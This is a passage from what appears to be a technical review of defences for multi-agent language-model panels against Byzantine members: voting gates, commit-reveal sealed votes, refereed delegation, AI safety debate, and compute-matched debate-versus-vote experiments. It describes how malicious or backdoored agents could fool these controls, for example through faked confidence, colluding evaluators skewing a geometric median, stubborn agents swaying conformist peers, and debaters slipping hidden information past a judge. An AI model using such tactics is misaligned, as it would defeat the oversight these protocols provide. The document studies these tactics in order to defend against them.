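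Measuring confidence from activations prevents members from misreporting it if the operator runs all the models and takes the measurements, but not if each company runs its own agent and reports its own figures. Even a correct measurement may not reveal a backdoored model, because Zheng and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise mistakes rather than sabotage.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes that the receiver should judge each answer instead. In its method, Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent goes through the following steps in each round:

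1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers and its own.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the assumed limit on unreliable neighbours.
4. It revises its answer after reading the rest.

The paper tested both methods on groups of seven agents in which the adversaries submitted a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents before and after a discussion in which every agent could talk to every other. The other three agents were two weaker honest agents and one adversary in the first three rows, and three adversaries in the last row.

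| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, contest mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Scoring at the receiver clearly prevents the collapse. But in all four tests, the strong agents were slightly less accurate after discussion than before. In the last test, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion, so a plain four-of-seven vote would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, a majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems.

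The discussion also took 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven calls for a vote without discussion. Each agent makes one call to answer and two more in each round.

Weaker members improved more. On MATH, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 26% to 34%. In a larger test of small open models on 500 mathematics problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42% to 55%, and the strong agents' rose from 68% to 72%.

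The method's guarantee depends on how well the agents score answers. If the network is well enough connected and no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But if an agent's model gives a wrong answer a high score, the agent keeps that answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* acknowledges that it tested only one kind of attack. The method ignores stated confidence, so false confidence cannot hurt it, and a harder test would use adversaries that design wrong answers to get high scores.

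### Choosing an answer without a leader

Many agreement protocols have a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. If the leader is Byzantine, the group may waste a round and have to start again with another leader. A mediocre proposal can also win enough votes even when another member has a better one.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, and separate evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The evaluators exchange scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents any of them from getting different scores for the same answer accepted by different peers. The protocol relies on a known limit on message delays. Each evaluator then combines the five-number scores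 for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a leader that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a majority. But they simulated these baselines by assuming that the leader's proposal would be of middling quality. With nine workers, this means releasing the fourth-best answer in one case and the fifth-best in the other. The comparison therefore shows that the evaluators' top choice was better than their middling ones, but not that DecentLLMs beats a plurality vote over the workers' answers.

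DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds per question, regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. The simulated leader-based protocols took longer with each additional Byzantine agent, but Jo and Park assumed the worst case, in which every Byzantine agent leads before any honest one does.

In one worked example, Jo and Park added Byzantine evaluators to eight honest ones. The Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to all others. The system chose a right answer with six Byzantine evaluators but the Byzantine worker's answer with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. Jo and Park give six as the limit in this case, but they also state that the geometric median withstands any minority, which would include seven of 15.

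The failure probably occurred because the seven fake scores were identical and the eight honest ones were spread out. In several dimensions, the geometric median can stay at a tight cluster even when a slightly larger group of points is scattered elsewhere. An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood the attack. The honest evaluators gave the best answer total scores between 66 and 100, and the Byzantine worker's answer between 0 and 39. Adding seven fake scores of 0 makes the best answer's median 66, and adding seven fake scores of 100 makes the Byzantine answer's median 39.

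Honest evaluators also make mistakes. In the same example, they ranked a wrong answer fourth, ahead of a right one.

### Agents that follow the majority

Language models may adopt an answer simply because others have chosen it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strong this tendency is in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

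Each of 50 agents started with a randomly chosen option from two that were equally good. One at a time, agents saw a list of the others' current preferences and chose again, until each had chosen about ten times. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

For nearly all the models, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the first option:

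P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. When the group is split 30 to 20, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time at β = 1 and 82% of the time at β = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour well.

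When the majority force β is below 1, a group settles on one option only by chance. To reach complete agreement quickly, a group needs β above about half the natural logarithm of its size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents. β fell as groups grew, so most models had a maximum group size for reaching agreement in a reasonable time. The maximum was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all far above a panel of seven.

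A voting gate may therefore gain very little from agreement among members that have seen each other's votes. The 50 agents unanimously chose an option that was no better than the others, only because it happened to get ahead.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and agents might behave differently when one answer is right. The same research group studied that case in two follow-up papers, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) gave models simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right on their own, but began to give wrong answers when they read that other participants had done so. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues,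 2026) found that a few agents that stubbornly backed one opinion could flip a whole population. The population kept that opinion after the stubborn agents had gone, so removing a Byzantine member after a discussion may not undo its influence.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested moved towards a group's answer when it was close to their own, but hardly moved when it was far away. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. An attacker might therefore do best with a few members that each suggest a small, plausible change.

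### Sealed votes first

Every member should vote before it sees any other member's vote or reasoning. To ensure this, a trusted gate only has to keep the votes private until all of them are in or the deadline passes.

Without a trusted gate, members can commit to their votes before revealing them. Each member combines its vote with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two, a short fingerprint that does not reveal them. Once all the hashes have arrived, the members publish their votes and random numbers, and everyone checks them against the hashes. Without the random number, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. A Byzantine member can still refuse to reveal its vote, which the others should count as a refusal to approve. The members also have to distribute the hashes and votes through an agreement protocol, or a Byzantine member could send different ones to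 different recipients.

If K sealed votes agree, the gate can release the output without discussion. If they don't, the operator has to decide whether to abstain or let the members talk and vote again. A second vote gives an attacker another chance to pass every bad change the first one stopped.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how discussion with Byzantine members changes the honest members' error rate. With two Byzantine members out of seven, K = 4 and an honest error rate of 10%, sealed votes pass 8.1% of bad changes, as in the earlier table. If discussion cut the honest error rate to 5%, the vote would pass 2.3% of them. If the Byzantine members' arguments raised it to 20%, the vote would pass 26%. Discussion also tends to make members err together, which could let even more bad changes through.

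The operator can measure this by running the same labelled questions with and without discussion and counting how many votes change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Some members should argue for the wrong answer during the test, because discussion that makes honest members more accurate may still be unsafe when one member is Byzantine. If discussion does not improve accuracy under attack in the test, the operator should keep the sealed vote.

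An operator who mainly fears false passes can also require K approvals before and after the discussion. The discussion can then block an output that passed the sealed vote, but it cannot release one that failed.

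## Setting up a fair comparison with debate and other adversarial protocols

A sealed vote is the natural baseline for any protocol in which members argue. It needs one call per member, and all the calls can run at once, so a vote of seven takes about as long as its slowest member. If honest members err independently, the binomial formulas predict how often the vote fails for each number of Byzantine members. Many debates start with a round of independent answers, so the later rounds have to improve on a vote over those answers by enough to justify the extra calls and time.

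Voting and debate rest on different assumptions. In a vote, a member that alone has the right answer still has only one vote, however good its reasons are. In a debate, members can refute each other in front of a judge, so one honest member may defeat any number of malicious ones, but only if the judge can follow the dispute.

### One honest party and a referee

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, worked out an exact version of this idea for ordinary computer programs. A client with a weak computer pays several servers to run a program and is sure to get the right result if at least one of them is honest. With two servers, it works like this:

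1. The client sends both servers the same program and input.
2. If they return the same result, the client accepts it.
3. If the results differ, the client asks each server for a hash of the program's complete state halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The client then halves that part in the same way.
4. Eventually the client finds a single step that both servers begin in the same state and end in different ones. It asks for the starting state, checks it against the hash that both servers gave, and runs that step itself.

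For a program with a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. *Specular* (2022) points out that nobody does extra work if the servers agree.

A dishonest server cannot evade the search. It agrees with the honest server at the start and disagrees at the end, so whatever it reports for the midpoint, one half must begin with agreement and end with disagreement. It also can't swap in a different state later without finding one that has the same hash.

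With more than two servers, the client can hold a tournament in which the winner of each dispute faces the next server. An honest server wins every dispute, so one honest server can defeat six dishonest ones, whereas a majority vote among seven servers can fail once four are dishonest. If no server is honest, the client accepts a wrong result.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to neural networks. Its referee first finds the training step where two servers diverged, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. If the servers save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

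Like classical voting, the method requires honest servers to produce exactly the same output. Rounding can differ between graphics processors, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of the arithmetic. On the processor they tested, the library made a Llama model with eight billion parameters take 98% longer to produce outputs.

Refereed delegation proves that a server ran the program correctly. If the program is a language model that overlooks a security hole in a proposed change, an honest server will report that the model approved the change. The members have to argue about the change itself to catch that mistake.

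### Debate in front of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such an argument as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to test for each setting.

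One of their examples works much like refereed delegation. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge only has to add up a few counts and check whether one number is prime.

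In a code review, Alice might claim that a change is safe, and Bob might name the function he thinks is dangerous. Alice argues that the function's input can never be harmful, Bob points to a line that lets harmful input through, and the judge reads that line.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that, with perfect play, debate could let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. They presented this as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly.

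The original scheme did not work well for processes that involve chance. Alice could choose each random outcome to suit her, so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. The honest debater might also have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that handle chance and keep the honest debater's work manageable, even if the dishonest one can do exponentially more work.

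Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe one of these protocols in detail. At each step of a computation, debater A states the probability that the next bit is 1. A random number to which both debaters contribute then decides the bit, so neither can choose it. Debater B can challenge any stated probability. If B does, the judge repeats that one step r times to check it, where

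r = 192 · d² · log 100

Here d is 150K rounded up, and K measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final result. Even for K = 1, r is about 20 million if the logarithm is natural. This number does not grow with the length of the computation if K stays the same, but no human judge could make 20 million judgements. The number comes from a proof, and a much smaller one might be enough in practice.

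The protocol guarantees that a debater who honestly defends a true claim wins at least two-thirds of the time. The operator could raise that to 91% by holding 15 separate debates and taking a majority vote of the verdicts.

### The judge's mistakes

A human judge may prefer a claim that fits what they already believe, or fail to understand the decisive point. Irving and colleagues listed both risks, and added that a debate follows one line of argument while many questions depend on weighing several. They also warned that a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Using the same model on both sides avoids that mismatch, but the two copies share blind spots, so neither will challenge a mistake that both make.

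In a small experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest agent 88.9% of the time. The agents explored 10,000 continuations before each move, while choosing random pixels required no search. The experiment shows that honesty had an advantage in this game, but not that debate was the best use of the computation.

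Honest debaters can also be wrong. Suppose one debater is honest and errs with probability e, the other is malicious, and the judge decides disputes wrongly with probability j. When the honest debater makes a mistake on a yes-or-no question, the malicious one can simply agree with it, and the judge never hears a dispute. The debate then fails with probability

e + (1 − e)j

A vote needs at least three members to withstand one malicious member. With three, it fails if either honest member errs, which happens with probability e + (1 − e)e, where e is the error rate of an honest member answering alone. So the debate is more reliable than this vote only if the judge's error rate in disputes is below e.

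Adding honest debaters makes it less likely that all of them miss a problem, but the judge still has to decide every dispute. If the judge errs in 5% of disputes and a malicious debater always starts one, adding debaters cannot bring the failure rate below 5% unless their arguments also make the judge more accurate. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges. That lowers the minimum failure rate if the judges err independently, but judges who read the same misleading argument may make the same mistake.

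### What each protocol costs

Let c be the cost of one run, such as one review of a code change. A vote that withstands f malicious members costs (2f + 1)c. A protocol that needs one honest party costs (f + 1)c plus the cost of settling disputes, D. It is cheaper if

D < fc

If a review costs $1 and f = 2, the vote costs $5 and the other protocol costs $3 plus D, the cost of disputes. The other protocol is cheaper if D is less than $2.

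D may grow with f. If each malicious party makes a different false claim, an honest party may have to win f disputes. If each dispute costs d, then D = fd, and the protocol is cheaper only if d is less than c, whatever the value of f. In refereed delegation, d is usually small because the servers repeat little of their work. In a debate between language models, one dispute may take several rounds of arguments and a judge's verdict, which can easily cost more than a review.

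Disputes arise only when parties disagree, so the average workload may be much lower than if every change were disputed. Two honest reviewers who each err independently on 10% of changes disagree on 18% of them. But a malicious party can start a dispute every time, and an operator who can't resolve that many disputes has no protection.

Requiring identical outputs can also cancel the saving. With the 98% overhead that Arun and colleagues measured, two runs come to almost 4c, more than three ordinary runs. Leaving disputes aside, refereed delegation would then save anything only for f of 50 or more. This assumes that the voters' outputs can be compared without matching exactly. If they have to match bit for bit, the vote needs the same library and the original formula holds.

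A protocol that needs only one honest member has a great advantage over majority voting if members turn malicious independently. If each of seven members has a 2% chance of turning, the chance that all seven do is about one in a trillion, compared with 5 in a million for four or more. But a single event that turns all seven defeats both protocols.

### Choosing the unit of compute

Researchers often compare a debate with a vote that generates the same number of answers. Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, and each writes a 1,000-token answer per round. In rounds two and three, each agent first reads all three answers from the previous round. The agents write nine answers, or 9,000 output tokens, and read 3,000 tokens in each of the six calls in rounds two and three, or 18,000 input tokens excluding the question.

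Services that run language models usually charge less for input than for output. If input costs a fifth as much, the 18,000 input tokens cost as much as 3,600 output tokens, so the whole debate costs as much as 12,600. For that money, the operator could buy 12 independent answers instead of nine. The match depends on the unit:

| Unit | What the debate uses | Independent answers for the same budget |
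|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | 9 | 9 |
| Output tokens | 9,000 | 9 |
| All tokens | 27,000 | 27 |
| Money, with input at a fifth of the output price | 12,600 output-token equivalents | 12 |
| Elapsed time | Three answers in a row | As many as the hardware can produce in that time |

With a long question, the number of independent answers that cost the same as the debate falls back towards nine, because the voters have to read the question too. If the question is 10,000 tokens long, each independent answer costs as much as 3,000 output tokens and the debate as much as 30,600, so the number is ten. A judge adds to the debate's cost. In the original example, a judge who reads all nine answers raises the number from 12 to 14, before writing a verdict.

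Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debates of three agents over three rounds with votes of nine samples. The debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, but used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

Protocols with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each protocol to generate up to 960 tokens per question, over up to three calls for the vote and seven for the debate. On one set of questions, the vote used a median of 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the debate used 422 to 518. Hu and colleagues called the limit a ceiling instead of a budget, and they did not count the tokens that the models read.

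An operator who pays per token should compare protocols at equal cost, and one who has to answer within seconds should compare them at equal response time. The report should also give the number of calls, input tokens and output tokens, so that readers with different prices can redo the comparison.

It also matters when the computation happens. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, after which an agent could answer without holding a debate. A test that runs a debate for every question provides little evidence about that use. If only one system has had debate training, the comparison has to include the resources used for that training.

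### What else has to be equal

The malicious members need the same opportunities in voting and debate. If they can agree on a wrong answer before a debate, they must be able to before a vote. They should also know which protocol they face and use the best attack on it, because a strong attack on one may be weak against the other. Testers know the most damaging attack on a yes-or-no vote but not the most misleading argument for a debate, so a test will tend to make debate look safer than it is. Testers can reduce this bias by giving the malicious debaters many practice rounds against the judge.

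For a fair comparison, both protocols need the same information and tools. If the judge of a debate can run the disputed code, the voters should be able to run it before they vote, because otherwise the comparison measures the value of running code.

A fair comparison also requires the debate and the vote to abstain equally often. If the debate returns no answer on a fifth of the questions and the vote answers all of them, the debate may make fewer mistakes just because it skipped the hard ones. The tester can adjust K until the vote abstains as often as the debate, then compare their mistakes.

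Researchers should tune the vote as carefully as the debate. Hu and colleagues found that one model solved 90.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with a single answer and no randomness, but only 74.7% with a vote of three answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls randomness. They had not adjusted the temperature for that model and suspected that this caused the drop. Debate scored 79.3%, so it would look successful if compared only with the vote, even though the single answer did better than both. A well-tuned vote might also stop sampling once one answer has a safe lead and use the remaining samples on harder questions.

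When a debate uses several different models, the vote should use the same ones in the same proportions. Ferreira and colleagues did this and also ran votes with the same spread of temperatures as the debates. Without such controls, a debate may outperform the vote only because its members are better or more varied.

Software faults can also bias the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues found that the transcripts of long debates sometimes exceeded the model's input limit without any warning. Fixing this alone moved debate from 1.8 percentage points behind the vote to level with it. Debaters also tend to quote other agents' answers before giving their own, so a program that records the first answer it finds may record another agent's. Ferreira and colleagues therefore counted the last answer.

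Counting wrong verdicts doesn't measure the risk that a debater passes the judge information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can do this and still win, by choosing which sufficiently accurate statements to make. The debater may pass very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A yes-or-no vote carries at most one bit, so each member has much less room to do this.

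### Reporting error against budget

A comparison at a single budget can favour either protocol. Suppose the members vote on bad changes, honest members independently miss 10% of them, and every malicious member tries to get them passed. A dispute costs as much as one review, and the judge decides 5% of disputes wrongly, however many members are malicious. The vote uses a simple majority, and the debate spends one review's worth of its budget on the dispute. The table gives the share of bad changes that pass:

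| Budget, in reviews | f = 1: vote | f = 1: debate | f = 2: vote | f = 2: debate | f = 3: vote | f = 3: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 27% | 6.0% | 100% | 15% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 34% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 11% | 5.0% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

With a budget of seven reviews, the vote is better against one malicious member and the debate is better against two or three. With 11 reviews, the vote is better in all three cases, because its error rate keeps falling while the debate's stays at the judge's error rate. If honest members shared mistakes, the vote's error rate would also stop falling at some point. An operator should test both protocols at several budgets and several values of f, and make a second table for good changes that fail review.

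The report must also state whether the number or the share of malicious members stays fixed as the panel grows. With one malicious member, going from three voters to nine cuts the failure rate from 19% to 0.5%. If a third of the members are malicious, the same increase cuts it only to 11%, and if their share exceeds the Byzantine limit, adding voters makes the result worse. A fixed number suits an attacker who has broken into a particular account, while a fixed share suits members drawn at random from a partly corrupted pool.

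The tester faces the same choice when replacing a debate of three agents, one of them malicious, with a vote of 12. If the attacker controls one instance, one of the 12 votes is malicious, and a gate with K = 7 passes 0.03% of bad changes. If the attacker controls a third of all instances, four votes are malicious, and the gate passes 3.8%.

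## What comparisons at equal compute have found

Most experiments that compare voting with debate use small open models, honest agents and questions with known answers. These experiments can show whether discussion improves honest members' answers more than extra votes would.

### Five voters against five debaters

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five agents on the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The agents answered 100 to 300 questions from each of seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The vote picked the most common of the five first answers. In the debates, the agents also read other agents' answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before voting. In some versions of the debate, each agent saw only some of the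 others' answers, or a central agent combined them.

| Average over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine versions of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For both models, voting on the first answers beat a single agent by a wider margin than any debate did. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain that earlier work credited to debate.

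The budgets were unequal, and the difference favoured debate. The best debates used 15 answers per question and the votes only five.

The vote's lead with Qwen comes from the 100 arithmetic problems, where it scored 99% and the best debate overall scored 76%. On the other six tests, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote leads even when the arithmetic problems are excluded. Choi and colleagues give no error margins for the votes or debates, and some tests were small. The margin of error on the 126 logic questions, for example, is about nine percentage points either way.

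In another test, the agents had different roles, such as doctor or programmer. With these roles, the best debate got 229 of 272 medical questions right and the vote got 224, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

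Suppose the right answer has 6 of an agent's 10 units of weight, so the agent is right 60% of the time. If all five agents are in this position, three of their five answers will be right on average. Adding these answers to the weights gives the right answer 9 of 15 units on average, which is again 60%. In a formula, if p is an agent's probability of being right and t counts the rounds,

E[p(t)] = p(t − 1)

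where E is the expected value given the agents' weights after the previous round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Any one debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which holds if all agents start with the same weights and hear each other. The second is that each agent counts every answer equally, regardless of the argument behind it. Debate is supposed to lead agents to give more weight to answers with better arguments, which the second assumption rules out, so the theorem shows only that debate needs agents who can tell good arguments from bad ones. In the experiments, individual agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models mostly could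 not tell them apart.

Discussion can make a vote less accurate even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right on 68% of two-option questions. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the vote is right only 60% of the time. This may be why longer debates usually scored lower than short ones.

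The theorem does not explain why Qwen scored 81% on arithmetic when working alone but only 67% after five rounds in which every agent saw every answer. Discussion seems to have lowered the agents' accuracy, unless the 512-token limit on replies cut off some answers.

Choi and colleagues also tested debates in which an agent kept any right answer it found. These scored about 82% to 84%, so agents in ordinary debates often found the right answer and then abandoned it. But this rule requires knowing the right answer in advance. When agents used the majority's answer as a guide instead, debate reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

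### Three debaters against nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues gave the vote as many answers as the debate. They ran 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters on 100 questions per test, and averaged the results over the models:

| Test | One agent | Debate, three agents and three rounds | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
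| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The only statistically significant difference was majority voting's lead over debate on common sense (p = 0.011). The budgets were matched only on generated tokens. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and still did not beat voting.

The same study also compared debate with voting for 80 teams of three different models, taking nine votes from each team. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, and a second set of questions gave almost the same result.

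When most of a team was wrong after the first round of debate, mixed teams overturned the wrong majority 63.7% of the time and teams of identical models 42.9% of the time. Identical models probably do worse because they share more mistakes, so fewer of them can point out the error.

Despite these corrections, debate did not outperform the nine-vote panel, partly because it also introduced errors. Agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The panel also had six more votes than the debaters had in their first round, and extra votes can overturn a wrong majority too.

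Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for up to three more. An operator who wants debate can therefore stop after one exchange.

Debate scored higher than voting in a few cases. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% with debate and 93.2% with voting. In teams of five that included the weakest model twice, debate led by 2.8 points on MMLU, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.6. Ferreira and colleagues examined 20 combinations of team type and test, so one such result could be due to chance. The result for strong teams may matter more, since the models operators use today are stronger than any of those tested.

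Debate also appeared to beat voting by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, though the difference was not significant. The researchers then found that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Independent voters often ran out of tokens before they reached an answer, while debaters could build on others' finished answers. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

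After this correction, debate generated only about 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote, because agents settled quickly once they had seen the others' answers. Debate might therefore be cheaper for questions that need long reasoning, if the operator pays mainly for generated tokens. However, the agents' prompts grew to more than 100,000 tokens in the last round.

### Revising without hearing from others

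Agents can also revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a model answer a question, revise their answers twice and then vote. They varied what the agents saw when revising. Their main test used Qwen2.5-7B on 1,017 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and repeated each problem three times:

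| What agents saw besides their own answer | Accuracy of the final vote | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' solutions (debate) | 58.8% ± 1.7 | 18,240 |
| Nothing (self-correction) | 61.0% ± 1.7 | 5,396 |
| Solutions to unrelated problems | 63.2% ± 1.7 | 13,410 |

The agents generated about the same number of tokens in all three versions, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as self-correction. Debate came last even though it again had the larger budget.

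Bertalanič and Fortuna report a p-value below 0.001 for this test, which compares debate with the unrelated solutions, not with self-correction. The gap between debate and self-correction is also unlikely to be due to chance, even counting the three runs of each problem as one. Self-correction solved 5.6% of cases that debate missed, and debate solved 3.4% that self-correction missed.

Surprisingly, unrelated solutions helped most. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that agents may have picked up useful arithmetic methods from them. The unrelated solutions also could not lead the agents to a shared wrong answer. Agents agreed more after debate (83.5%) than after self-correction (73.0%), but their final vote was right less often after debate.

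The experiment does not show that self-correction beats a plain vote. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so a vote on those answers could not have scored higher. But the first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning, and revising let the agents write more. A fair comparison would allow each voter in the plain vote the same amount of reasoning from the start. In a separate test, a single agent with ten times the usual output limit did about as well as the whole debate or better, which suggests that the extra reasoning mattered a great deal.

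Two other models were tested on only 100 problems per test. On GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% with self-correction and 20.7% with debate, and agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Part of this drop may be due to the limit of 350 tokens per reply. Under the same limit, 82% of Ministral's answers on a second test, MMLU-Hard, were unusable, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for that test only. Self-correction then led debate by only 3.3 points on MMLU-Hard. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant difference between the two methods on either test.

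### When a debate is worth calling

Debate might still be useful if the operator used it only on questions that suit it. Hu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, comparing a single answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two agents followed by a moderator's verdict. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, debate beat the vote by 3.4 points with Llama but lost by 2.0 with Ministral. On school mathematics with Llama, debate lost to the vote by almost 23 points.

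Debate used far more of the shared token limit than the vote did, and it processed the passages seven times instead of three. As a result, its win over the vote with Llama on MuSiQue took 2.4 times as much compute.

If someone who knew the answers had picked the best protocol for each MuSiQue question, accuracy would have been about 14 points above that of the best single protocol. Some of that gain would be luck, since picking the best of three attempts helps even if all three use the same protocol.

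Complete disagreement among the three votes was the most useful warning sign. In those cases, debate raised Llama's accuracy from 16% to 35% and Ministral's from 19% to 25%. When all three votes agreed, debate lowered accuracy slightly. Debating only when all three votes differed beat the best single protocol by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

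Hu and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of drawing more votes on those questions. When all three answers differ, voting cannot choose between them, so almost any extra computation could help.

The rule also misses many questions on which debate would have helped. With Llama, debate was right and the vote wrong on 47 MuSiQue questions. The three votes had all differed on 16 of these, split two to one on 14, and agreed on the same wrong answer on 17. (The paper's abstract says that 66% of these votes were unanimous, but that figure includes the two-to-one splits. The unanimous share was 36%.)

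Hu and colleagues tried to find unanimous answers that were wrong by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then asking it to keep or change the answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 in which it had been right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but the question was useless for deciding when to call a debate because the response was the same for right and wrong answers.

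### Auditing the reasoning

A majority vote ignores how the members reached their answers. Yang and colleagues built a system called AgentAuditor that uses this information:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps.
2. It merges similar steps into a tree, so agents stay on the same branch for as long as they reason alike.
3. Where the tree forks, a language model called the auditor reads the steps before the fork and a few steps on each branch, and picks the better-supported branch.

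If three agents wrongly skip converting hours into minutes and two do the conversion, the auditor only has to compare the steps where their solutions differ, which is easier than solving the whole problem.

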